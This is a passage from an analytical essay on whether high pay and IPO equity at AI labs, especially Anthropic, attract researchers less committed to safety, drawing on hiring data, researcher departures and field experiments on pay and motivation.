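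Amodei's defenders can point out that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. He set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026, months before the mockery, so it was not a response to it. His interest in giving also seems to be much older than his wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) retells a story from another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, about a car ride he and Amodei spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, when both were doctoral students. Kaplan joked that they had "so much largesse" to hand out.

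The pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. But Canelakes noted that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also face a lock-up of up to a year, so nobody can yet judge them by what they have given. If they keep the promise in full, each will still have about $4 billion at the IPO price.

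Even a founder who means to give everything away has reason to want a high share price. If a safety delay cut the price by a quarter, the pledge would be worth $28 billion less, and a founder could sincerely call that a loss to the world's poor. The pledge is good evidence that Amodei does not want the money mainly for himself, but much weaker evidence that money will not influence his decisions.

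The pledge also leaves the founders' control of the company intact. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a co-founder who keeps only 2 per cent of the shares held at the IPO can still help decide how the special share votes. This fits poorly with Amodei's statement in the January essay that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic could answer that the founders' votes protect the mission from outside shareholders, the danger Landymore had in mind. If the founders gave up control to prove that they were not greedy, they might hand the company to investors who care more about profit.

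The IPO itself does not contradict the mission. Anthropic has always said that it wants to succeed commercially as well as build AI carefully, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to show both were possible. Having both goals makes inconsistency hard to prove, but it also lets Anthropic present almost any profitable decision as serving the mission.

### The dropped safety pledge

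Landymore's most damaging example was Anthropic's pledge to stop unsafe training, which the company dropped in February 2026. He also criticized its work for the US military and intelligence agencies, but that criticism is more about how people use its models than whether money drives the company.

Anthropic dropped the promise, but its leaders can still halt training if a model is unsafe. Under the old promise, a failure to guarantee safeguards was in itself a reason to halt, whatever competitors were doing. Now, with competitors catching up and investors watching, the leaders have to make that decision each time.

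Amodei described such pressure on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible", he said, as quoted in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more on safety than other companies, and that it was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year.

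"Survive" is a surprising word for a company that had just raised $30 billion, and growing tenfold is a far more ambitious goal than surviving. But AI companies have to arrange computing power long before customers pay for it. By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so a sharp fall in growth could endanger it. Anthropic chose to make those commitments, though, and each one makes a long pause for safety harder to afford.

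Some people who share Anthropic's stated concerns have lost confidence in it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than the August jokes, because they want the mission to succeed. The spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision. At the Nasdaq on the morning of the IPO, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

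The critics have found something close to a real inconsistency here, because Anthropic asks recruits to accept a sacrifice that it no longer commits to making itself. It asks applicants to consider that their shares could become worthless for the sake of safety, but it withdrew its own promise to stop training when competition made that promise too hard to keep.

That is a good reason to distrust the company's assurances, but it does not make the reported worry about recruits mistaken. If anything, it strengthens the case for hiring people who would object next time.

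## The view that researchers choose employers for more than pay or mission

A third view is that much besides money and mission decides where a researcher works, whereas Amodei's defenders and critics mostly argued as if a recruit comes for one or the other. Axios gave a version of this view in the article that started the dispute, listing other things top researchers say they care about, including computing power, a say in what the company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. An executive recruiter said the motive was partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world".

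If this is right, a recruit who is indifferent to Anthropic's mission may be nearly as indifferent to its shares.

### What else a lab can offer

Computing power matters because a researcher with a new idea for training large models can test it properly only on thousands of expensive chips, which few employers own. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* adds a company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use that position responsibly. The latter is close to what Anthropic means by its mission, so this view includes the mission as one reason among several.

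Researchers may value the freedom to choose how they work more than a senior post. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Alexandr Wang, the newly hired head of its superintelligence laboratory. "You don't tell a researcher what to do", he said afterwards (The Next Web, 2026). He gave up little by leaving, since he went on to raise $1 billion for his own company.

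Some people at Google DeepMind have a similar complaint. Managers there tightened the rules on publishing research and moved many people onto Gemini, Google's main AI model. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This explanation fits people who left to found start-ups better than those who went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also build products.

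Researchers also choose employers for their colleagues. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel worked with John Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and joined Anthropic shortly after he did. Someone who follows a trusted collaborator may have thought little about the new employer's mission or share price.

Some people leave because they object to what their employer does. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June and gave the deal as his reason.

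Google denies that large numbers of people left over the contract. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), the company said it was losing AI staff at a lower rate than a year earlier and that more than 90 per cent of people offered an AI job accepted. But anonymous sources told the same reporters that the contract often came up in exit interviews. Both accounts can be true, because a Nobel laureate and a junior engineer count equally in an overall departure rate.

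None of these motives guarantees that a researcher will accept a safety decision that requires sacrifice. Someone who joined a lab for its computing power has reason to resist a halt in training, and someone who wants to be first has reason to resist a delayed release. Amodei's reported worry was about money, but the argument for caring about motives also applies to ambition.

### The fear that AI will take over researchers' work

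Some researchers want to earn as much as possible now because they expect AI to do their work soon. Axios reported on 3 August that they believe the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said even clients with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their position changed.

Suppose an engineer earns $600,000 a year and expects to work for another 20 years. Their future salary totals $12 million, and a grant of shares worth $2 million equals a sixth of that. Now suppose the engineer expects AI to take over this work in three years and leave only jobs that pay $100,000 a year. Their future salary falls to $3.5 million, and the same grant equals more than half of it. The engineer has more reason to pursue the grant in the second case, whatever their commitment to safety.

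The people who feel this pressure most may also be the people Anthropic most wants to hire. Anthropic's mission rests on the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and anyone who shares that belief has reason to doubt that their own skills will keep earning them as much. An applicant may therefore ask anxiously about equity because they take the company's forecasts seriously.

There is little evidence that this fear is common. Axios did not say how many researchers have it, and Shulman hears from people worried enough about money to hire an adviser. A respectable reason for wanting money also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A safety decision that cut the share price would hurt an engineer who expects three good years more than a colleague who expects 20.

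Many in the industry expect AI models to begin improving themselves soon, and that expectation can also pull people towards the work they find most important. Axios suggested in June that researchers are deciding where they want to be when that happens. A committed researcher might accept lower pay to join a lab that does the work they care about.

### Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI

On Tuesday 28 July 2026, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and others, citing her health. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and wrote that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She wanted work that was more "predictable" and "scoped". The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports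 that OpenAI had confirmed by the next day that she was coming back, although its headline puts the gap at two days.

At OpenAI she is to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The Next Web considered this odd given her wish for a calmer job. But more important problems don't necessarily require longer hours. A researcher with one defined task can have an easier life than a co-founder who also has to worry about staff, investors and the next product.

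The timing suggests that she and OpenAI had been talking before she resigned, which is normal and does not make her account less credible. Neither her pay at OpenAI nor what she gave up by leaving Thinking Machines is public. The start-up had raised $2 billion a year earlier, so her stake was probably valuable.

Weng was also the fourth of the lab's six co-founders to leave within a year. By May, 13 of its 42 founding members had left, while Meta and OpenAI were offering very large pay packages. One person's illness cannot explain so many departures, but Weng may still have left for the reason she gave.

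### Noam Shazeer and John Jumper leave Google

Noam Shazeer, who jointly led the Gemini project, announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI. The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI* dates the announcement to Wednesday 17 June, while Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, dates it to Thursday 18 June. Jumper announced his move to Anthropic on Friday 19 June. Axios's article of 3 August mistakenly places both departures "last month", which would be July, although they were reported in June.

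Neither man had given a public reason when Kahn wrote on 23 June. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Shazeer called the decision difficult and praised both his old and new teams. He will lead OpenAI's research into the architecture, or basic design, of AI models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

Google paid the reported $2.7 billion in that headline in 2024 to license technology from Character.AI, the chatbot company Shazeer had co-founded, in a deal that also brought him and some of his researchers back to Google. The sum is often taken as the price of Shazeer's loyalty, but Kahn wrote that he is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* suggested that "the problem may not be compensation" if neither prestige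 nor money could keep such people.

That inference is weak, because money gives a person a reason to stay only if they would lose it by leaving, and Kahn presumed that any period Shazeer had to serve under the deal was over. OpenAI could also offer shares ahead of an expected IPO, with more room to rise than those of a company as large as Google.

Shazeer's history is better evidence of other motives. He first left Google in 2021, frustrated that the company was slow to release a chatbot he had helped build. Kahn reported that current and former staff still describe Google as bureaucratic and risk-averse. Shazeer may well have left again for a similar reason, though he has not said so.

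Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, matters more to the dispute over Amodei's remark because he went to Anthropic. Kahn, who had interviewed him many times over four years, doubted that money was his main motive and thought he would leave only for a better scientific opportunity. Some evidence supports Kahn's view. Amodei had recently said that Anthropic intended to do more in biology, while science seemed to be losing priority at DeepMind. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left.

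Still, this is a journalist's impression, and Jumper has not explained why he joined Anthropic. He did so about five months before its IPO, and the size of his share grant is not public. He could have wanted all three: the biology, the shares and a safer approach to AI.

### The recruits who left Meta

Meta led with money in its 2025 recruiting campaign. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each spent less than a month at its superintelligence laboratory before returning to OpenAI that August, according to The Decoder (2025). Their reasons did not become public, and after so short a stay, they may just have changed their minds.

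Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, joined Meta in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. He left for OpenAI after barely seven months, Business Today (2026) reported. OpenAI had pursued him for months. Before leaving, he told colleagues that he was happy at Meta, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*.

His package was spread over several years and depended on milestones, so he had probably received only a small part of it when he left. He may have given up a large sum for work he preferred. But companies that hire senior people often make up for the pay they forfeit, and what OpenAI paid him is not public. Meta's figures are also disputed. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quotes a company spokesperson who called reports of packages worth up to $300 million false.

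Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, moved in the other direction. He first turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, then joined the company a few months later. In the months between, he would have looked like someone money could not sway. Amodei treated his own employees' refusals that summer as proof that they believed in the mission, but some of those refusals may also have been temporary.

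Nobody in these cases gave money as the reason for moving. This is to be expected, because people write departure notes for their old and new colleagues, and neither group would be pleased to read that they moved for better pay.

### Hires and departures

Figures on thousands of employees avoid some of the problems of individual stories. The most detailed set, which Nolan published on 27 August, comes from Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about skilled workers. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff, and it may have missed people with little public record.

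Its main measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Average yearly growth in these staff since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its latest figure covers a different year from the others, and a quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled the data in August. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

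The 22 to 1 ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a company is hiring, so it isn't a reliable measure of loyalty. If two firms each start the year with 1,000 employees and lose 100 of them, but one hires 150 people and the other hires 1,500, the first has 1.5 hires per departure and the second has 15, even though their employees were equally likely to leave.

In general, the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the departure rate, plus one, if both rates are shares of the staff at the start of the year. The first firm grew by 5 per cent and lost 10 per cent, which gives 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. The second grew by 140 per cent and also lost 10 per cent, which gives 14 + 1, or 15.

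The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many people left the real companies. At 152 per cent growth, a ratio of 22 implies that Anthropic lost about 7 per cent of its starting staff in a year. OpenAI's figures imply about 21 per cent. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. Anthropic probably lost people at a lower rate than OpenAI, and its growth widened the gap between their ratios. If Anthropic had lost the same 7 per cent but grown only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been under 5.

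Fast growth can also lower the departure rate itself for a while, because most of the company's employees are new and few people leave a job in their first months.

A falling ratio is just as ambiguous. DeepMind's could have dropped because more people left, because the company hired fewer people, or both. Google said its losses of AI staff had slowed, which is compatible with Zeki's figures if hiring slowed even more.

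*Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a study by the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hired engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. That ratio agrees with Zeki's figure for Meta but is at most about a seventh of Zeki's figure for Anthropic. SignalFire counted people with ordinary engineering titles, while Zeki counted research and advanced-engineering staff, and the two covered different periods. Neither difference obviously explains such a wide gap.

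SignalFire had earlier measured retention by following a fixed group of people, which kept company growth from distorting the result. Anthropic's 80 per cent rate in that work is the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was then so small that a few resignations could have erased its two-point lead over DeepMind. These employees also joined before the pay boom, so their staying is weak evidence about the newcomers of 2026.

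The same research found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the figure was almost 11 times. SignalFire expected some of this because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team ready to move.

### What a record of job moves can show

A low departure rate is consistent with loyalty but doesn't establish it. Loyalty means staying despite a good reason to leave, and job records don't include the offers people turned down, so an engineer who refused $100 million and one whom nobody tried to hire both appear as employees who stayed.

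Motives are harder still to infer. A researcher who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer of 2026 might have objected to the Pentagon contract, wanted shares before the IPO, preferred Anthropic's models or followed a friend. The database would show the same two employers and the same date in each case. SignalFire's data come largely from public career profiles, yet it asserts that culture, challenge and trust in leadership are the main things that keep top engineers. They may well be, but finding out would require asking the engineers and allowing for their wish to give an answer that reflects well on them.

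Even retention is hard to interpret, because unvested equity also gives employees who have lost interest in the mission a reason to stay. Anthropic's low departure rate is what one would expect whether employees are devoted to the mission or waiting for their equity to vest.

This hold is weaker on the most sought-after people. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argued that founders have little to fear from giving up shares when almost any other AI start-up looks very lucrative, and that many can now sell some of their shares privately long before an IPO. Kahn reported that Google began granting some of its top researchers stock options that vest faster than usual to keep them from leaving for companies like Meta. Faster vesting makes a grant more attractive at first, but it also shortens the time that the grant gives an employee a reason to stay.

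## Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

Amodei's reported worry depends on the claim that high pay changes who comes to work at a company. Economists have tested this in public-service jobs, where governments and charities have similar worries about motives, and their results differ.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a lab offers engineers $300,000 a year, and 100 people apply, all of them committed to its mission. When it raises the salary to $600,000, the same 100 people apply, along with 900 others who care only about the pay. The committed share of applicants falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, although the number of committed applicants has not changed.

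The effect on the staff depends on how well the lab can recognise commitment. If it fills 50 posts by choosing applicants at random, it hires 50 committed people at the lower salary and about five at the higher one. If it could recognise commitment perfectly, it would hire 50 committed people at either salary. The only differences at the higher salary would be that it paid them more and had to interview many more candidates.

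Higher pay may also attract committed people who could not otherwise afford to take the job, perhaps because they have debts or support a family. If the new salary attracts 200 of them as well, 300 of the 1,200 applicants are committed. That is still only 25 per cent, but a lab that can recognise commitment now has three times as many committed candidates and can hire the most capable of them.

The salary could also put committed people off, for instance if they take it as a sign that the lab cares mainly about profit. If 40 of the original 100 don't apply and the 900 still do, only 60 of 960 applicants are committed. This loss is worse for the lab than dilution, because the lab can't hire people who never applied, however good its interviews are.

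If all the original applicants were committed, the share of committed applicants must fall once anyone uncommitted applies. If only half of the original applicants had been committed, the share would have risen whenever more than half of the newcomers were.

### How a mission can stand in for pay

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models workers who care about what their employer does. In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort makes success more likely. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for success. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction from success, which the model expresses as an amount of money.

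A worker who succeeds receives a bonus b and also gains m, the value they place on the mission. The worker's effort, e, is also the probability of success. The burden of effort is e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. The worker chooses e to maximize e(b + m) − e²/2, which gives e = b + m. An extra dollar of mission value therefore raises effort as much as an extra dollar of bonus.

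The employer's average gain before the fixed wage is (V − b)(b + m), where V is what success is worth to the employer. The gain is largest when b = (V − m)/2, or at b = 0 if the worker values success more than the employer does. Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the employer and the model's unit is a million dollars. The best bonus for a worker with no interest in the mission is $300,000, which gives the project a 30 per cent chance of success. For a worker who values the mission at $200,000, the best bonus is only $200,000, and the chance of success rises to 40 per cent.

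Those figures assume that the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere. Suppose competition from other employers means that bonus and mission together must be worth $500,000. The uncommitted worker now needs a bonus of $500,000 and the committed one $300,000. The employer still pays the committed worker $200,000 less, but other employers set the market rate from which that discount is taken. Rising pay at a mission-driven company therefore does not prove that its staff have become less committed.

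Besley and Ghatak used this idea to explain why American non-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay more closely to financial results as competition increased. In their explanation, the managers could have had the same motives as before but better offers from profit-making hospitals.

The theory also covers profit-making companies with a mission, and Besley and Ghatak gave the cosmetics retailer The Body Shop as an example. They warned that such an employer can lose its advantage if workers expect it to abandon the mission later. In the model, this expectation lowers m, so the employer has to pay more for the same effort. Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt unsafe training, which could have had this effect on employees who valued the promise.

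In the model, employers can see who is committed, which makes hiring much easier than it is in practice. But even when employers can't see this, the discount can help screen out uncommitted workers. In the example, an uncommitted worker who could get $500,000 elsewhere would refuse $300,000, so the low offer attracts only people who value the mission, while an offer at the full market rate could attract uncommitted workers too.

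### Three field experiments

Several economists have tested who applies for a job by randomly varying the advertisements or offers, so that differences between the applicants should come from what they were told. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013) varied the salary for a government job in Mexico. Deserranno (*Financial Incentives as Signals*, 2019) varied the advertised earnings of health promoters in Uganda. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020) studied health workers in Zambia, but varied how strongly the posters stressed a career instead of varying the pay.

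| Country | Job | What varied | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | Full-time community development agent for the federal government | Monthly salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos (about $375 or $500) | 106 recruitment sites, 2,254 applicants |
| Uganda | Part-time health promoter for the charity BRAC | Advertised monthly earnings of 7,000, 30,000 or 200,000 shillings (about $2, $9 or $59) | 315 communities, 4,863 potential applicants |
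| Zambia | Community health assistant in the civil service | Poster stressing career prospects or service to the community | 48 districts, 1,585 interviewed applicants |

### When high pay puts committed people off

Only the Ugandan experiment found clear evidence that high pay drives committed people away. BRAC's health promoters visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They receive no salary but earn a margin on goods such as soap, salt and painkillers that they sell on their rounds. Their earnings vary widely, so Deserranno could show women different figures, all taken from what existing promoters earned. The actual terms were the same for everyone.

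J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the high earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the low figure about two. In an earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the high figure as when they saw the low one. Women who had volunteered were 36 per cent less likely to apply when they saw the high figure.

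Deserranno's explanation is that the women used the pay to guess what the job was like, because neither BRAC nor the job had existed in their villages before. In a separate experiment with 6,845 women, 40 per cent of those who saw the low figure thought promoters worked mainly to earn money and not to improve health. The share was about 7 percentage points higher among those who saw the high figure. The inference was reasonable, because promoters had to sell a lot of soap to earn a lot.

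The difference persisted among the women BRAC hired. When given a chance to donate privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the high figure gave 55 per cent less than those recruited with the low one. They were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some may have quit out of disappointment, because most could never earn the sum on the leaflet. When Deserranno adjusted for how public-spirited the women were, the gap in quitting shrank by 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that motivation explains much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

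BRAC responded by changing its recruitment. It now puts more stress on the voluntary side of the job and less on the earnings.

Deserranno limited the argument to unfamiliar jobs. When applicants already know the employer and the work, she wrote, they don't read that message into high pay, so it attracts people who want money without driving away those who want to help. This is the first case in the worked example, where higher pay adds 900 newcomers and drives nobody away.

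Frontier labs are far better known than BRAC was in those villages, so this kind of loss should be smaller for them. But an applicant can know a lot about Anthropic's models and still be unsure how seriously its leaders take safety. Very high pay might make that applicant more doubtful, although the company's decisions about safety are surely better evidence.

### When higher pay attracts more motivated people

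The organisers of the Mexican programme had a worry very like Amodei's. They thought they had to pay well to get skilled people to work in remote and violent areas. But according to Government Executive (2013), they feared that too high a salary would attract people "in it just for the money and not for the cause".

The results did not support this. Sites that offered 5,000 pesos drew applicants who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and did better on a reasoning test. These applicants also scored slightly higher, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, on a standard public service questionnaire, which measures agreement with 40 statements on subjects such as social justice, compassion and self-sacrifice.

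The evidence on applicants' past behaviour was less favourable. About 61 per cent of applicants at the low-pay sites reported doing charity work in the past year, compared with about 51 per cent at the high-pay sites. The researchers found no difference in volunteering, or in how much of an imaginary 50 pesos applicants would give to a stranger.

The questionnaire was also part of a job application. Applicants did not know whether their answers would count, and those competing for the better salary had more reason to make themselves look good. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign of this in the patterns of answers. Their results are good evidence that a pay rise of a third did not seriously damage motivation, but weaker evidence that the rise improved it.

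They suggest that higher pay could attract more committed people because those people may also be more valuable to other employers. Suppose one candidate could earn 3,000 pesos a month elsewhere and values public service at 500. This person will take a government job that pays at least 2,500. A second candidate could earn 5,000 elsewhere and values public service at 1,000, so needs at least 4,000. A salary of 3,750 attracts only the first, less committed candidate. A salary of 5,000 attracts both and raises the average level of commitment.

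The argument works only if market value rises faster than commitment. In the example, the second candidate values public service at 500 pesos more than the first but could earn 2,000 more elsewhere. If the two traits are unrelated in the population, higher pay instead lowers the average applicant's motivation in the model.

Pay also affected who could take the job. The programme selected eligible applicants at random for offers, and 43 per cent of those assigned the lower salary accepted, compared with 58 per cent of those assigned the higher one. The gap was wider for posts more than 200 kilometres from home. Among people the programme reached, about a quarter accepted such a post at the lower salary and about 80 per cent at the higher one. Some of those who refused may have cared a great deal about the work but been unable to afford the move.

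### From applicants to hires

The people an employer hires can differ a good deal from those who apply. In Zambia, applicants who saw the career poster had better exam results than those who saw the community poster. They scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for the community, 2.34 against 2.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those the selection panels chose, both groups scored 2.55.

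Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what talented applicants give up. The job paid about $290 a month. Suppose the most committed people in a district value helping the community at $110 a month. The ablest person willing to take the job could then earn $400 elsewhere and would have to be among the most committed. If the poster also advertises career prospects worth $50 a month, an equally committed person who could earn $450 elsewhere may apply. Some less committed people apply too, because someone who could earn $400 elsewhere now needs to value the work at only $60. A panel that hires for talent picks the candidate who could earn $450, who is abler than the best candidate before and just as committed.

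The panels hired largely for talent. An applicant with one of the three best exam results in the area was 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the job, while being among the three most community-minded raised the chance by only 3 to 7 points. The researchers calculated that if the panels had picked at random, the career group would have been slightly less community-minded than the other group.

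The people recruited with the career poster also each made 94 more household visits over 18 months, 29 per cent more than the others. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21 per cent in the other areas. An employer that makes a job less attractive to keep out ambitious people can therefore lose a lot of good work.

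BRAC's guidelines for selecting promoters in Uganda also favoured women who valued the job's effect on the community. That did not remove the difference, because some of the most committed women had never applied. In Zambia, committed and talented people still applied, so the panels could choose them.

The experiments also differed in what they varied. The highest advertised figure in Uganda was nearly 30 times the lowest and made the job look like a business. The two Mexican salaries differed by a third and were for the same government post. The Zambian posters advertised a career in the health service, which may appeal both to people who want to help and to people who want to get ahead.

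A more recent experiment suggests that changes in recruitment sometimes have little effect. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested ways to improve public services in Sierra Leone after the Ebola epidemic. They found that financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, while recruitment changed little.

### Pay and the people already hired

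A separate claim is that money weakens the motivation of people who already have the job. Someone who once worked late because the research mattered might come to expect pay for the extra hours. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. It would affect long-serving employees as much as new ones, so an employer could not prevent it by hiring more carefully.

The three experiments provide little evidence on it, because the researchers designed them to isolate selection. Deserranno kept actual earnings the same for everyone. Ashraf and colleagues gave all recruits the same information about careers during a year of training, so that later differences in their work would come from who had applied. Besley and Ghatak's theory treats each worker's motivation as fixed.

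The Zambian training produced one suggestive result. The researchers gave recruits 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. After learning about the career prospects, people who had answered the community poster put 27 per cent more weight on career and 15 per cent less on service. They may have been responding to the new information, and they were no more likely than other recruits to leave. But Ashraf and colleagues could not entirely rule out that the news discouraged some of them.

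The Axios sentence was about new talent, so it concerns selection, which is easy to confuse with a loss of commitment among existing staff when a company is growing. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 employees, of whom 800 are committed, to 5,000, of whom 2,000 are. The committed share has fallen from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. The original 800 may all still be committed, in which case 1,200 of the 4,000 newcomers are too. Or half of the 800 may have lost interest, in which case 1,600 of the newcomers are committed. Newcomers and older staff would then be equally committed, at 40 per cent, and a chief executive who blamed recruitment alone would be wrong.

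### Choosing between several million-dollar offers

The best-paid job in these experiments was worth about $500 a month, and only 14 per cent of the Mexican applicants had work when they applied. A leading AI researcher may have several offers worth millions of dollars, and not all of the mechanisms behind the three results apply to such a person.

The reassuring result from Zambia applies least well to Anthropic. Ashraf and colleagues said the most important condition for expecting the same result again is that talented people can earn more in other jobs. Otherwise, they wrote, everyone with high ability would apply, whatever their motives. A talented person who takes a modest village job gives up higher pay, but an engineer who joins Anthropic may be taking the best-paid offer available, in which case hiring the ablest applicants does not help select the committed ones.

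At this level, the amount matters less than how it compares with other offers. Suppose 1,000 engineers each have offers from three labs. A hundred are committed to one lab's mission, and the other 900 care only about money. If all three labs pay the same, the 900 split evenly, and that lab gets 400 people, a quarter of them committed. If it pays slightly less than the others, it gets only the 100 committed engineers. If it pays slightly more, it gets all 1,000, and the committed share falls to a tenth. Real motives are more mixed, but when offers are close, a small difference in pay can greatly change the share of recruits who are committed.

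This helps explain the timing of Amodei's reported worry. As the IPO approached in the summer of 2026, the prospect of a steep rise in Anthropic's share price could have moved the company from the second case to the third without any increase in salaries. OpenAI could offer a similar prospect, so these recruits may have split between the two companies.

The Mexican result gives the best argument for paying well anyway. Suppose one researcher has a rival offer of $3 million and values Anthropic's mission at $500,000, while another has an offer of $600,000 and values it at $100,000. A package of $600,000 attracts only the second, who is less committed. To get the first, Anthropic must pay at least $2.5 million. If many of the people who care most about AI safety are also the most sought after, a lab that pays modestly to keep out people who come for the money will lose them. This is plausible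 because people who took powerful AI seriously early have had longer to become good at building it. But the experiments don't show how commitment and market value are related among AI researchers.

The argument from affordability is weaker for top researchers. Someone choosing between $1 million and $2 million can afford to take the lower offer, and may feel freer than most people to choose based on mission. The argument applies better to Anthropic's lower-paid jobs, such as recruiting, and to people who would otherwise stay in universities or charities.

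The experiments also measured a different kind of commitment from the one a safety company needs most. A committed health worker visits more households week after week, and a supervisor can count the visits. At Anthropic, the critical test might come once in several years, when an employee has to accept a decision that costs them millions of dollars. An experiment in Uganda came closest to testing this. Researchers asked newly hired women to give up a little of their own money, and those attracted by the high earnings gave about half as much as the others.

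## Whether an employer can tell who is committed

High pay does less harm to an employer that can recognise the applicants who care only about money. Economists call it screening when an employer tries to learn a trait that applicants can hide. Skill is fairly easy to screen for with a programming test, but commitment is harder because an engineer who doesn't care about Anthropic's mission can claim to.

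Every applicant gains by saying that the mission matters most to them, and can say it without giving anything up. If committed and uncommitted applicants all say it, an interviewer learns nothing from hearing it. The employer needs a question or a choice to which the two groups respond differently. Anthropic tries to ask such questions in its culture interview. Its programme for matching employees' gifts of shares offers such a choice, but only to people it has already hired.

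### What the culture interview asks

Mills reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. A former employee told her that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script. This may be why applicants remember the best-known question differently. One described the extreme version, in which a safety decision makes the shares worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could affect revenue.

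A weakness of the stock-to-zero question as a test of commitment is that applicants give up nothing by answering it well. Since August 2026, anyone who follows the news has also known that it may be asked. Even taking the job afterwards involves little sacrifice, since an applicant who puts the chance of a decision that would send the stock to zero at one in a hundred should value the shares only 1 per cent less.

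The question is also about how applicants would feel, which isn't quite what the company needs to know. The applicant who wrote about it on Blind admitted they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. But most people would be unhappy to lose millions of dollars, including many who would support the decision. If interviewers mark that answer down, they favour people who are less honest or better at guessing what the interviewer wants to hear. The post is weak evidence that interviewers do this, since the applicant may have misread the interviewer's reaction.

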